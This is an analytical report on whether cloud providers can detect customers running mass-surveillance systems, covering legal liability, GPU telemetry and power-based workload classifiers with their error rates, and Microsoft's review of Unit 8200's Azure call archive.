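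### Does the law reward ignorance?

If a provider is liable only for abuse it knows about, a cautious lawyer might tell it not to investigate. Several laws seem to encourage this. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material until it knows about it. Lu notes that online platforms in the United States must report any child abuse images they find but have no duty to search for them.

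However, a provider can't easily stay ignorant. It already holds usage records, its engineers may know what a system does, and outsiders can inform it. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (December 2025) warned Microsoft's chief executive and president that the company's services to the Israeli military could make it liable for aiding and abetting atrocities. A letter like this doesn't prove the abuse, but an executive who receives one can hardly claim that nobody raised it.

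US courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court applied this to people who believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The test would cover a manager who suspected mass interception and ordered staff not to look at the account, but probably not a provider that never thought to ask.

Finding abuse is also less legally risky than the lawyer's advice implies. The platforms in *Taamneh* won even though the court assumed they knew that the Islamic State group was using them. The Digital Services Act protects hosts that investigate in good faith. According to the commentary on the Guiding Principles, due diligence can help a company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps, but it doesn't automatically excuse the company.

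I think the argument is right that a provider is legally safer not asking if it rents out general-purpose machines, doesn't help design the customer's system and has received no specific complaint. The argument is much weaker once there is a credible report about a specific customer and use. The Cisco ruling lowers the legal risk to US companies of knowing about abuse, so they have less reason to avoid looking, but also less reason to act on what they find.

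### The case for neutral infrastructure

Many civil liberties advocates don't want infrastructure companies to investigate their customers. A provider that can inspect a ministry's files can also inspect a newspaper's, and governments will ask it to. In 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, shortly after a senator's staff asked the company about it. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that the government inquiry was the reason. But acceptable use policies are broad enough that a company under political pressure can usually cite some clause as grounds for dropping a customer.

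Advocates also object to how much power this gives to a few companies. In 2017 Matthew Prince, head of the internet security company Cloudflare, cut off a neo-Nazi site. He told his staff he had done it because he was in a bad mood, and that nobody should have that power. An infrastructure company often can't remove one harmful file or function, so it has to cut off the whole customer, which also affects people who did nothing wrong. It also has no court-like procedure for hearing the customer's side. An automated scan might flag a human rights group that stores videos of torture as readily as it would flag the torturers.

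One reply is that confidentiality is supposed to protect people from those with power over them, so a security service has a weaker claim to it than a newspaper does. A ministry that stores a population's phone calls is using confidentiality to hide what it does to that population. The provider could also limit its checks to the usage records of customers with police, military or intelligence functions. And some providers have already given up neutrality, since a company that sends engineers to help build a surveillance system can't claim that it only rents out machines.

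The neutrality argument seems convincing to me as a case against scanning everyone's content, but it is a weak reason not to ask a police force why it has ordered a face-matching service. Cases in between are harder. With a small security contractor that serves both aid agencies and governments, for example, it isn't obvious who needs protecting from whom.

### Could US law compel providers to monitor?

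The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, so a provider that searches its own servers for its own reasons doesn't violate it. Lu argues that this changes if a statute forces the provider to search, because a court may then treat the provider as a government agent.

US case law on child abuse images suggests what the law could require of compute providers. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court distinguished a duty to report known images from a duty to scan for them, and held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan. In another case, Facebook only had to state its own business reason for monitoring. By analogy, Congress could probably require providers to report abuse they already know about. A duty to search customers' content would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, since providers do not currently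 search it and could hardly claim that they had chosen to.

The people searched must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks customers who encrypt their data have a good claim to one, though the legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and the courts have not settled the question. Customers have a weaker claim to privacy in their usage records, because they have shared those with the provider.

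Appeals courts disagree on whether officials may open a file without a warrant when a provider's software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. A provider might therefore need staff to review flagged material before reporting it, which would expose more customer data to more people.

Lu also argues that a law forcing providers to write decryption tools could be unconstitutional compelled speech, because code can count as expression. A duty to report routine figures such as computing time would probably be constitutional.

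Compulsory monitoring could still be lawful. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests run by private railways under federal rules were government searches, but upheld them as reasonable because they served public safety. The following year it held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico. A foreign intelligence agency renting servers abroad would probably have little protection under that reasoning. An American company such as LEO Technologies would have a much stronger claim to protection for its jail-call transcripts.

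## Can workload signals tell surveillance from ordinary computing?

Telemetry is attractive for detecting abuse because it contains no customer content and software can check it for every customer at once. Researchers have built programs that use telemetry to tell whether a GPU is training an AI model. These programs are usually right in tests, but none can recognise surveillance. More research might not change that, because a GPU matching the faces of missing children behaves much like one matching the faces of protesters.

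### From nine readings to a probability

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a regulator or a cloud company could catch someone secretly training AI models. They used software that NVIDIA supplies with its GPUs to take nine readings from each chip once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data going into and out of the chip. Taking these readings doesn't measurably slow the customer's work.

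A program that sorts cases into categories is called a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari built and used theirs like this:

1. They cut the readings into short windows. A 30-second window holds 30 values for each of the nine readings, or 270 numbers.
2. They reduced each window to 166 summary numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics such as the average, the maximum and the spread of each reading. Others describe patterns over time, such as whether power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle, how long the chip sits idle, and how quickly its memory fills.
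3. They gave a learning algorithm thousands of windows, each labelled with the work the GPU was really doing. The algorithm built 400 decision trees from them. A tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, for example whether average power is above a certain level.
4. For a new window, the classifier combines the results of the 400 trees into a probability that the GPU is training a model. Whoever runs the classifier decides how high the probability must be to count as a flag.

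A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low threshold, and a compute provider to choose a higher one to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

The method works because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, and repeats the same cycle for hours or weeks. In each cycle, the model computes an answer, as it does in inference, then works backwards through the calculation to find out how to adjust its parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much computing as the first, which accounts for the extra energy.

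To recognise training, though, the classifier needs a workload's pattern over time as well as a snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari compared how much arithmetic various jobs do for each byte they fetch from memory, and 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training fell within the range typical of training.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to some of the most powerful data-centre hardware. AI training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines.

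The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows as training or not training in runs outside its learning data. It found 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false positive rate). Accuracy on ordinary workloads stayed above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the learning data. However, customers can disguise their workloads, and the classifier detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises when its learning data contained no examples of them.

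These rates are for 30-second windows, but a provider wants to know about customers. A day contains 2,880 windows, so if the errors were spread evenly, a GPU that never trained anything would set off about 88 false flags a day. In practice the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and a provider could ignore isolated flags, but the study doesn't report an error rate per customer.

The test also left out much of what cloud customers do. Rahman and Tajdari say their workloads did not include AI services with many simultaneous users, large data-processing jobs or predictive analytics, and used at most eight GPUs at a time. A classifier may well misjudge a bank's fraud-detection system if it was never trained on one.

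### Measuring the power cable

Software on a machine that the customer controls could report false readings, so some researchers measure the electricity directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces, 930 of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary work came from 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

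Their classifier sorted the ordinary traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training is a short, quiet phase in which the model updates its parameters. On the hardest disguise, detection ranged from 48% to 88%, but adding a rule that checks for this phase raised it to at least 98%.

Such a classifier may not work as well on someone else's recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two published versions on a language model reading users' prompts, which is inference. One version labelled every window as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the windows but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. Kimpson's equipment sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of the errors, but a provider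 would still have had no way to know beforehand which version to trust.

Kimpson's own method works without examples of forbidden work. The person checking the GPU first records the work that its operator has declared. Software learns what that work looks like and raises an alarm at anything different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one GPU, the method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A conventional classifier that Kimpson fitted to the same GPU raised three false alarms in under half an hour of ordinary text generation, but that test was too short to give a reliable rate.

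An alarm under this method means only that the GPU did something its operator hadn't declared. Kimpson found that hidden training and ordinary non-AI computing scored about the same. The method also needs a complete list of permitted work, recorded over several days, because with a recording from one day the software flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A treaty could require such a list, but a cloud company leases computers for any lawful purpose, and its customers change what they run all the time. A customer could also abuse people while doing only the work it declared. If a police force declared face matching, the software would learn to recognize face matching and would raise no alarm when the force started using it on protesters.

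On a bare machine, the provider may have little besides the power reading, and power alone is a poor guide even to the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total power, so different workloads can produce identical readings. A few operations that use a lot of energy can draw as much power as many that use little. Kimpson and his co-authors measured how much the energy per operation varies on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector relying on the meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's maximum in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. An inspector who could also rerun the declared work under known conditions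 could reduce the figure to 5.9%.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case in which an outsider can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. The outsider sends the GPU a puzzle that takes a known amount of work and times the answer. Some puzzles need a lot of parallel work, some need a long sequence of steps that extra processors can't shorten, and some need large matrix multiplications like those in AI models. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. A separate test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory. The paper presents the results as rough indicators of activity, so at best a provider would learn that the customer's chip is in use, which it already knows from billing.

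### The type of computation is not its purpose

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes workload classification as mostly a choice between training, inference and work unrelated to AI. A call centre and a wiretap would differ in the customer's code and data, which providers don't collect.

Rahman and Tajdari's test data included inference runs with Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anybody can download and that a surveillance agency might use. Those runs had the label "inference", the same as a chatbot's. A perfect classifier would therefore give the same result for transcribing a podcast, a jail's phone calls or a nation's intercepted calls. The non-AI category included video processing along with physics simulations. Gargiulo and Kulp's collection had no speech, face or video work.

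Other researchers have made finer distinctions with WAVE, a tool that reads detailed counters inside the GPU while a language model runs. Its developers' published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether the model is larger or smaller than its operator says. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so a provider could hardly run WAVE continuously on a paying customer's work.

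*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes a cheaper approach. Its software learned the power pattern of training from the Llama family of language models, then recognised training of the Qwen family. Training an image-recognition network produced a clearly different pattern. The tests used a single GPU under controlled conditions, but they suggest that a provider might be able to tell networks that process images from those that process text.

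*Energon* (2025), a study of how trade secrets leak, showed that a GPU's power and temperature can reveal the design of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Veiled Pathways*, a study of GPUs shared between customers, used traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer to identify which language model another customer was running, according to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026). After *Energon*, NVIDIA recommended turning off telemetry where customers share a chip or use confidential computing. A provider that took this advice could lose the readings a classifier needs for the customers who care most about secrecy.

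No published study seems to identify speech recognition, face matching or video analytics from outside the machine. In the closest one, *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024), Arefin and Serwadda measured power at a computer's display and USB ports to try to infer the structure of an image-recognition network and to tell which of ten videos the GPU was rendering. The video test was about recognising footage the observer already has, so a provider couldn't use it to find out that an unfamiliar video shows a protest.

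Somebody may well build a detector for face matching, and it would be useful to a provider that leases bare or virtual machines. At present, such a provider might learn only that a police force runs inference. With the detector, it would know that the customer matches faces, but as in the Delhi case, it still wouldn't know whose faces they were.

The signals that come closest to revealing a customer's purpose do so by revealing content. Some language models send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes a system, MoEcho, that reconstructs what such a model wrote by observing which experts it used. A provider that did this would be indirectly reading its customer's documents. Customers and lawyers accept telemetry because it reveals so little about content, and a provider can't keep that advantage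 while using telemetry to find out whose calls a ministry is transcribing.

Some abuse also leaves little trace in GPU readings. An archive of recorded calls, like the one on Azure, needs no GPU until someone transcribes or analyses the recordings.

### Why cryptocurrency mining is easier to catch

Cryptocurrency mining is the best example of a forbidden use that a provider can recognise from the outside. Miners earn coins by performing enormous numbers of repetitive calculations. Cloud companies look for mining partly because criminals who break into a customer's account often use the account to mine and leave the customer with the bill. Hackers did this with an Amazon cloud account belonging to Tesla.

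Researchers have detected cryptocurrency mining from several kinds of signal. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, used processor counters that record low-level events. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), researchers ran a program that imitates a miner on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. The GPU drew a steady 87 watts, about double its idle power and a quarter of what it drew during training. Its clocks ran at full speed, but its reported utilization was 0%. None of the other five workloads tested produced this combination of readings.

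Cryptomining is recognisable because miners can't choose the calculation. According to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025), the currency's rules fix the algorithm, and changing it means revising the protocol that all its users share. Miners also tend to work in pools, which use a standard form of communication that is visible in network traffic, though miners can change this more easily than the algorithm.

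A provider also doesn't need to know why somebody is mining. *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates* (2014) describes an attempt to tell Bitcoin mining from Litecoin mining using summary data that did not expose customers' content. The two looked almost identical in that data, so the researcher combined them into one category, which did no harm because the aim was to find mining of any kind. But a provider that combined searches for missing children with searches for protesters would lose the only distinction it cared about.

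A provider can also easily find out whether it was right to flag an account for mining. A customer whose account has been hijacked wants to know and will say that the mining isn't theirs. If a customer mines openly, the provider can ask them to get permission or tell them to stop, and a short email exchange can clear up a mistaken flag. With surveillance, the customer who could confirm the suspicion is usually the one committing the abuse, and the victims don't know which company to contact. The provider gets little feedback, so it can't easily improve its detector.

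Feedback matters because a classifier learns from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari could produce hundreds of training runs themselves. A provider can't carry out mass surveillance to get examples, so it would have to use the few cases that journalists, courts or whistleblowers have exposed. A classifier trained on those would learn what past abusers' systems looked like, which may reflect their budgets and choice of software more than the abuse.

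### Three thousand innocent customers

Suppose somebody nevertheless built a detector of repressive systems as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's detector of AI training. No such detector exists, and nothing in their results suggests that one could be that accurate, but the calculation shows the difficulties a provider would face even with one.

Take a provider with 100,000 customers, 10 of whom run repressive systems. The base rate is therefore 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 98.9%, the detector would flag 9.89 of the 10 on average, so nearly always all of them. There are 99,990 innocent customers, and a false positive rate of 3.06% means that it would also flag about 3,060 of those. The share of flags that are right is

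9.89 ÷ (9.89 + 3,060) ≈ 0.3%

or about one in 310. The headline accuracy is misleading here because Rahman and Tajdari tested on a collection in which most runs were training. About 97% of their classifier's flags were correct, but a flag is much more likely to be right when the thing sought is common. Improving the recall to 100% would hardly help, since the detector already finds nearly all the guilty customers. The false positive rate has to fall:

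| False positive rate | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 3,060 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% |

For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 innocent customers. That is around 300 times lower than the false positive rate for detecting training, which is an easier problem.

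It would also be hard to prove that a detector was that good. If a tester checks n innocent customers and finds no false flags, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true false-flag rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 innocent customers with no false flags. Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that weren't training. Even with no errors, a test of that size could show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

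Suspending all 3,070 flagged customers to stop the 10 abusers would be indefensible, because some of the innocent ones would be hospitals, newspapers or police looking for missing children. The provider could conceivably ask every flagged customer about its systems, but at two hours of staff time per inquiry, this would take about 6,100 hours, or more than three years of work for one person. Since almost every answer would be innocent, staff would probably start accepting answers without scrutiny, including those from the abusers.

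A provider can improve the odds that a flag is right far more by narrowing the group it examines. Suppose it could pick out the 500 customers that have police, military or intelligence functions, and that all 10 customers running repressive systems were among them. The same detector would flag those 10 and about 15 innocent customers, so 40% of its flags would be right. Matching that across all 100,000 customers would require a false positive rate about 200 times lower.

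But a provider that could pick out those 500 customers would barely need the detector. It could ask each of them what their systems are for, making 500 inquiries instead of 3,070. This works only if the provider knows which customers belong on the list, and a security service that rents servers through a front company would not be on it.

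## How did Microsoft learn what Unit 8200 stored on Azure?

Microsoft learned what Unit 8200 stored on Azure from the Guardian and two partners, which reported in August 2025 that the unit had kept recordings of Palestinian phone calls there since 2022. Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly its counterpart to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry that May and said it found nothing wrong. About seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft had found enough in its own records to switch off services.

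### The first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, an AP story reprinted by Value The Markets, reported that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

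Microsoft (2025) answered on 15 May with an unsigned blog post. The company had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, and the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft acknowledged that the reviews did not cover the ministry's own servers or its government cloud.

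The post also said that militaries typically use their own or defence contractors' software for surveillance. Even if that is true, Unit 8200 mainly needed Microsoft to store the recordings, not to supply surveillance software.

Microsoft did not name the outside firm, publish its report or say whether anyone had spoken to the Israeli military (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, demanded the full report. One member, whom Microsoft had fired after he helped organise an unauthorised vigil, called Microsoft's statement a "PR stunt".

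### What the reporters had

The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August 2025 with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained a cache of internal Microsoft documents.

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that in late 2021 Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. By early 2022, engineers from both sides were working together daily. The unit told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. On Azure it could keep the calls of millions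 of people, and its staff spoke of a goal of "a million calls an hour".

Several of the Israeli sources defended the project, saying it had prevented attacks and saved lives. Another officer said that when the army needed to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the archive.

In 2022, Israeli government lawyers warned that foreign courts could make a cloud company hand over data if they suspected that its use violated human rights. The project went ahead anyway, with most of the stored data in the Netherlands.

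A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians on its services, that the 2021 meeting had concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended for ten minutes. The Israeli military first replied that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping it, or had ever helped it, to store or process data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that Israel's defense ministry had been using its storage in the Netherlands.

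### What the second review examined

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. From the start, the company ruled out opening the ministry's files. The table lists the kinds of evidence that remained and what each could reveal in principle.

| Evidence | Did the review use it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
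| Financial statements | Yes | What the ministry bought, and when |
| Internal documents, emails and messages | Yes | What staff planned with the unit, and what they had heard |
| Storage use in the Netherlands | Yes | How much data the ministry kept there |
| Use of AI services | Yes | Which tools the ministry ran, such as translation |
| The ministry's files | No | Whether they were phone calls, and whose |
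| The reporters' sources outside Microsoft | Only through the published reports | What the unit collected and how officers used it |

On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The only elements he named were the storage in the Netherlands and the AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

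Microsoft seems to have been firmer in private. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) carries a Guardian report that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms by storing the surveillance data. Business records alone could hardly have established that, so Microsoft must have combined them with the published reporting or with staff messages that it hasn't described.

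### How much speech fits in 11,500 terabytes?

According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025. The reporters called this equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dividing one figure by the other gives the bit rate, which is the amount of data that each second of sound takes up:

Bit rate = (11,500 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (200 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 128,000 bits per second

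A landline call carries 64 kilobits per second in each direction, so storing both speakers on separate tracks takes 128 kilobits per second, which is also a common rate for compressed music. That rate fits recorded speech, but it is suspiciously round. The reporters probably calculated the hours by dividing the terabytes by a standard audio rate, in which case the hours add no information beyond the volume.

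The same space would hold plenty of other things that an army owns:

| Type of data | Amount that fits in 11,500 terabytes |
|---|---|
| Calls, with both speakers at 64 kilobits per second | 200 million hours |
| Calls compressed to 12 kilobits per second, roughly as mobile networks do it | 2.1 billion hours |
| Drone or security video at 5 megabits per second | 5 million hours |
| Photographs of 5 megabytes each | 2.3 billion |
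| Backups of office computers, 500 gigabytes each | 23,000 computers |

The unit's reported practices don't settle the matter either. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* reports that the unit usually kept the audio for about a month. If the unit had reached its goal of a million calls an hour and the average call lasted three minutes, a month of calls would come to 36 million hours, or about 2,100 terabytes at 128 kilobits per second. But the archive of calls held some 8,000 terabytes, according to CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*. The unit would have had to keep every call for nearly four months to fill the archive, unless the calls were longer or the archive also held other data.

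The volume is much more informative if you know that the files are audio. At 128 kilobits per second, 8,000 terabytes is about 139 million hours. Divided among 50,000 suspects, that would be nearly 2,800 hours each, or almost four months of continuous audio. So either the unit had kept its suspects' calls for years or it was recording far more people than its suspects. A provider that knew a signals intelligence agency was storing this much audio would have a strong reason to ask about mass interception, and it could learn both the volume and the file type without opening any files.

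### Why did the first review miss it?

The billing and storage records already existed in May, but the reviewers were asking more broadly whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which invoices can't show. By August they had a named unit, a country and a type of data to check, and they could at least use invoices to confirm that a customer rented a lot of storage in the Netherlands.

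Microsoft also changed how it described its rules. In May it said its terms forbade customers to harm people or affect them in ways that the law prohibits. In August it stressed that its standard terms rule out mass surveillance of civilians. Under that reading, storing the recordings was itself a breach, even if no one could trace a call to an airstrike.

Interviews were also a poor way to learn what Unit 8200 stored on Azure, because they depended on the candor of the staff who worked with the unit and knew the most about it.

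None of this fully excuses the first review. AP had already linked Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200 and reported that the military used Azure to process intercepted material. The reviewers could have started with those subscriptions, added up their storage by region and asked the account team what the unit was storing in the Netherlands. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to investigate further. Its staff estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the documents +972 Magazine describes. But outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were careless or misled, because Microsoft has published neither report in full.

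### What the staff in Israel knew

The leaked documents do not seem to state explicitly what the project was for. But an Israeli intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's local subsidiary had clear hints, because Unit 8200 had told them that it was out of server space and that the files were audio. The source said the executives were not supposed to know exactly what the files were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* relays the Guardian's report that Microsoft engineers were asked not to use the unit's name.

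In August 2025 Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that Microsoft executives in the United States were concerned that staff in Israel might have hidden key details of the company's relationship with Unit 8200. The Guardian later reported that investigators had looked into whether local employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

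In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after four years. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* attributes his departure to an inquiry by global management. It reports that a team came to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defence ministry, and questioned Haimovich about a claim that local management had not been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. Several governance managers also left. Globes also reported that Microsoft France would run the branch temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynetnews. Microsoft did not mention the inquiry as a reason when it announced Haimovich's departure, and it declined to comment on the reports.

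Engineers may have stayed silent because security clearances can bar them from telling their own employer what they have seen, but Microsoft hasn't said that secrecy rules stopped anybody from reporting Unit 8200's archive. Concern for their careers or sympathy with the customer would explain the silence equally well. They may also have thought there was nothing to report, since the chief executive appeared to support the project.

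Microsoft's headquarters had at least some information about the plans. The meeting with Nadella took place there, and the leaked documents describing the plans were Microsoft's own.

### The recordings moved to another provider

Unit 8200 hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the investigation was published, without waiting for Microsoft's review, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered requests for comment. In a statement printed in the Irish Examiner's *Human rights groups allege Microsoft Ireland's data processing on behalf of IDF*, Microsoft has since confirmed that the customer moved its data to another provider, which it did not name.

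The Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleges that Microsoft helped the ministry transfer the data. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) describes whistleblowers' screenshots that purport to show the company raising the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data can flow in and out of an account at one time. The council says the transfer began on 7 August, one day after publication and eight days before Microsoft announced its review. It argues that by helping, Microsoft put the evidence beyond the reach of European regulators.

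Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to transfer it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation. The last point is probably correct, since the investigators had decided not to look at the files. Removing the files would matter far more to a data protection regulator, which can demand access.

If the allegation is true, Microsoft also missed a chance to detect possible abuse during the transfer. Moving 8,000 terabytes in eight days requires an average of about 93 gigabits per second. When a customer needs its limits raised for such a transfer the day after newspapers accuse it of mass surveillance, its provider has an unusually clear reason to ask what the data is.

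Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive off Azure by the time Microsoft disabled the services on 25 September. The cutoff still deprived the unit of Microsoft's AI tools and made it pay for a move, but it probably did little for the people in the recordings. A new provider would have to learn about the customer from scratch, and Amazon and Google work for the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, whose terms reportedly make it harder for them to cut a customer off.

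The unit could also stop renting altogether. One source told +972 Magazine that using Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers would have. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) presented the cutoff as support for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel must become self-sufficient in security industries. If the army stopped renting, no outside company would hold even the billing records.

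Microsoft still has a contract with Israel's defence ministry. Globes expected the ministry to renew it at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for desktop software, after defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

### Five changes at Microsoft

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published a final summary. Covington had finished its work and its factual findings had not changed. The company announced five measures:

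1. It will strengthen the review that national security deals go through before anyone signs them.
2. It will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. It will periodically review its acceptable use and national security policies, and how they apply when a project grows or a war breaks out. Its human rights team will reconsider what should trigger extra checks.
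4. It will give employees clearer guidance on what customers may do and when to escalate a concern.
5. It will offer more ways to report concerns, including a section of its internal reporting portal called Trusted Technology Review, which accepts anonymous reports.

All five depend on people noticing something and passing it on. None would give Microsoft a new technical signal or a right to open customers' content. The third could matter most in a case like this one, where the archive grew after the contract was signed. A rule requiring Microsoft to question an intelligence agency after a large rise in its foreign storage would have applied to Unit 8200 years before the Guardian's report. Microsoft has not said whether its new triggers include anything so specific.

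The reporting channel addresses a real failure, because some employees who had evidence took it outside Microsoft, giving documents to the Guardian and later to campaigners. Smith announced the channel in the autumn of 2025, after the first leaks. It may not reach the employees who know most, because someone on a small cleared team is easy to identify even if the form is anonymous, and the channel can't lift a duty of secrecy to a foreign state. Microsoft also fired several employees for disruptive protests over Israel. They weren't fired for reporting, but a worried engineer might not rely on that distinction.

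The digital rights organisation EFF wrote in May 2026 that Microsoft had done more than Google or Amazon, which have not responded to criticism of their own Israeli contracts in the same way. But it criticised Microsoft for not disclosing its full findings, exactly which services it suspended or what safeguards now apply. The EFF also said the public should not have to infer a link between Haimovich's departure and the inquiry. The Decoder pointed out that the June summary did not mention the departures.

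In August 2025 Microsoft promised to share the review's factual findings. Since then it has released only a few sentences on the central question of what the ministry did. In December 2026 a coalition of legal groups wrote to the company again, asking for the full report and an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

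### Do other customers raise the same question?

Dozens of Israeli army units, not only Unit 8200, have bought Microsoft's cloud services. According to a software industry source cited by Globes, the later inquiry found other uses that Microsoft considers breaches of its terms. If so, Microsoft found them itself once it had a reason to look, which would be the best evidence so far that a provider can detect this kind of abuse. The June summary contains nothing about these other uses.

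A similar question has come up in the United States over Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. The figures again come from leaked files. ICE had about 400 terabytes on Azure in July 2025 and almost 1,400 in January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples* (2026). The agency uses face recognition, phone trackers and drones, but the files don't show what it stores. At the bit rate worked out above, 1,400 terabytes would hold 24 million hours of calls, but the same space could just as easily hold office documents and email. ICE's budget and workforce also grew quickly in those months, which could account for much of the increase.

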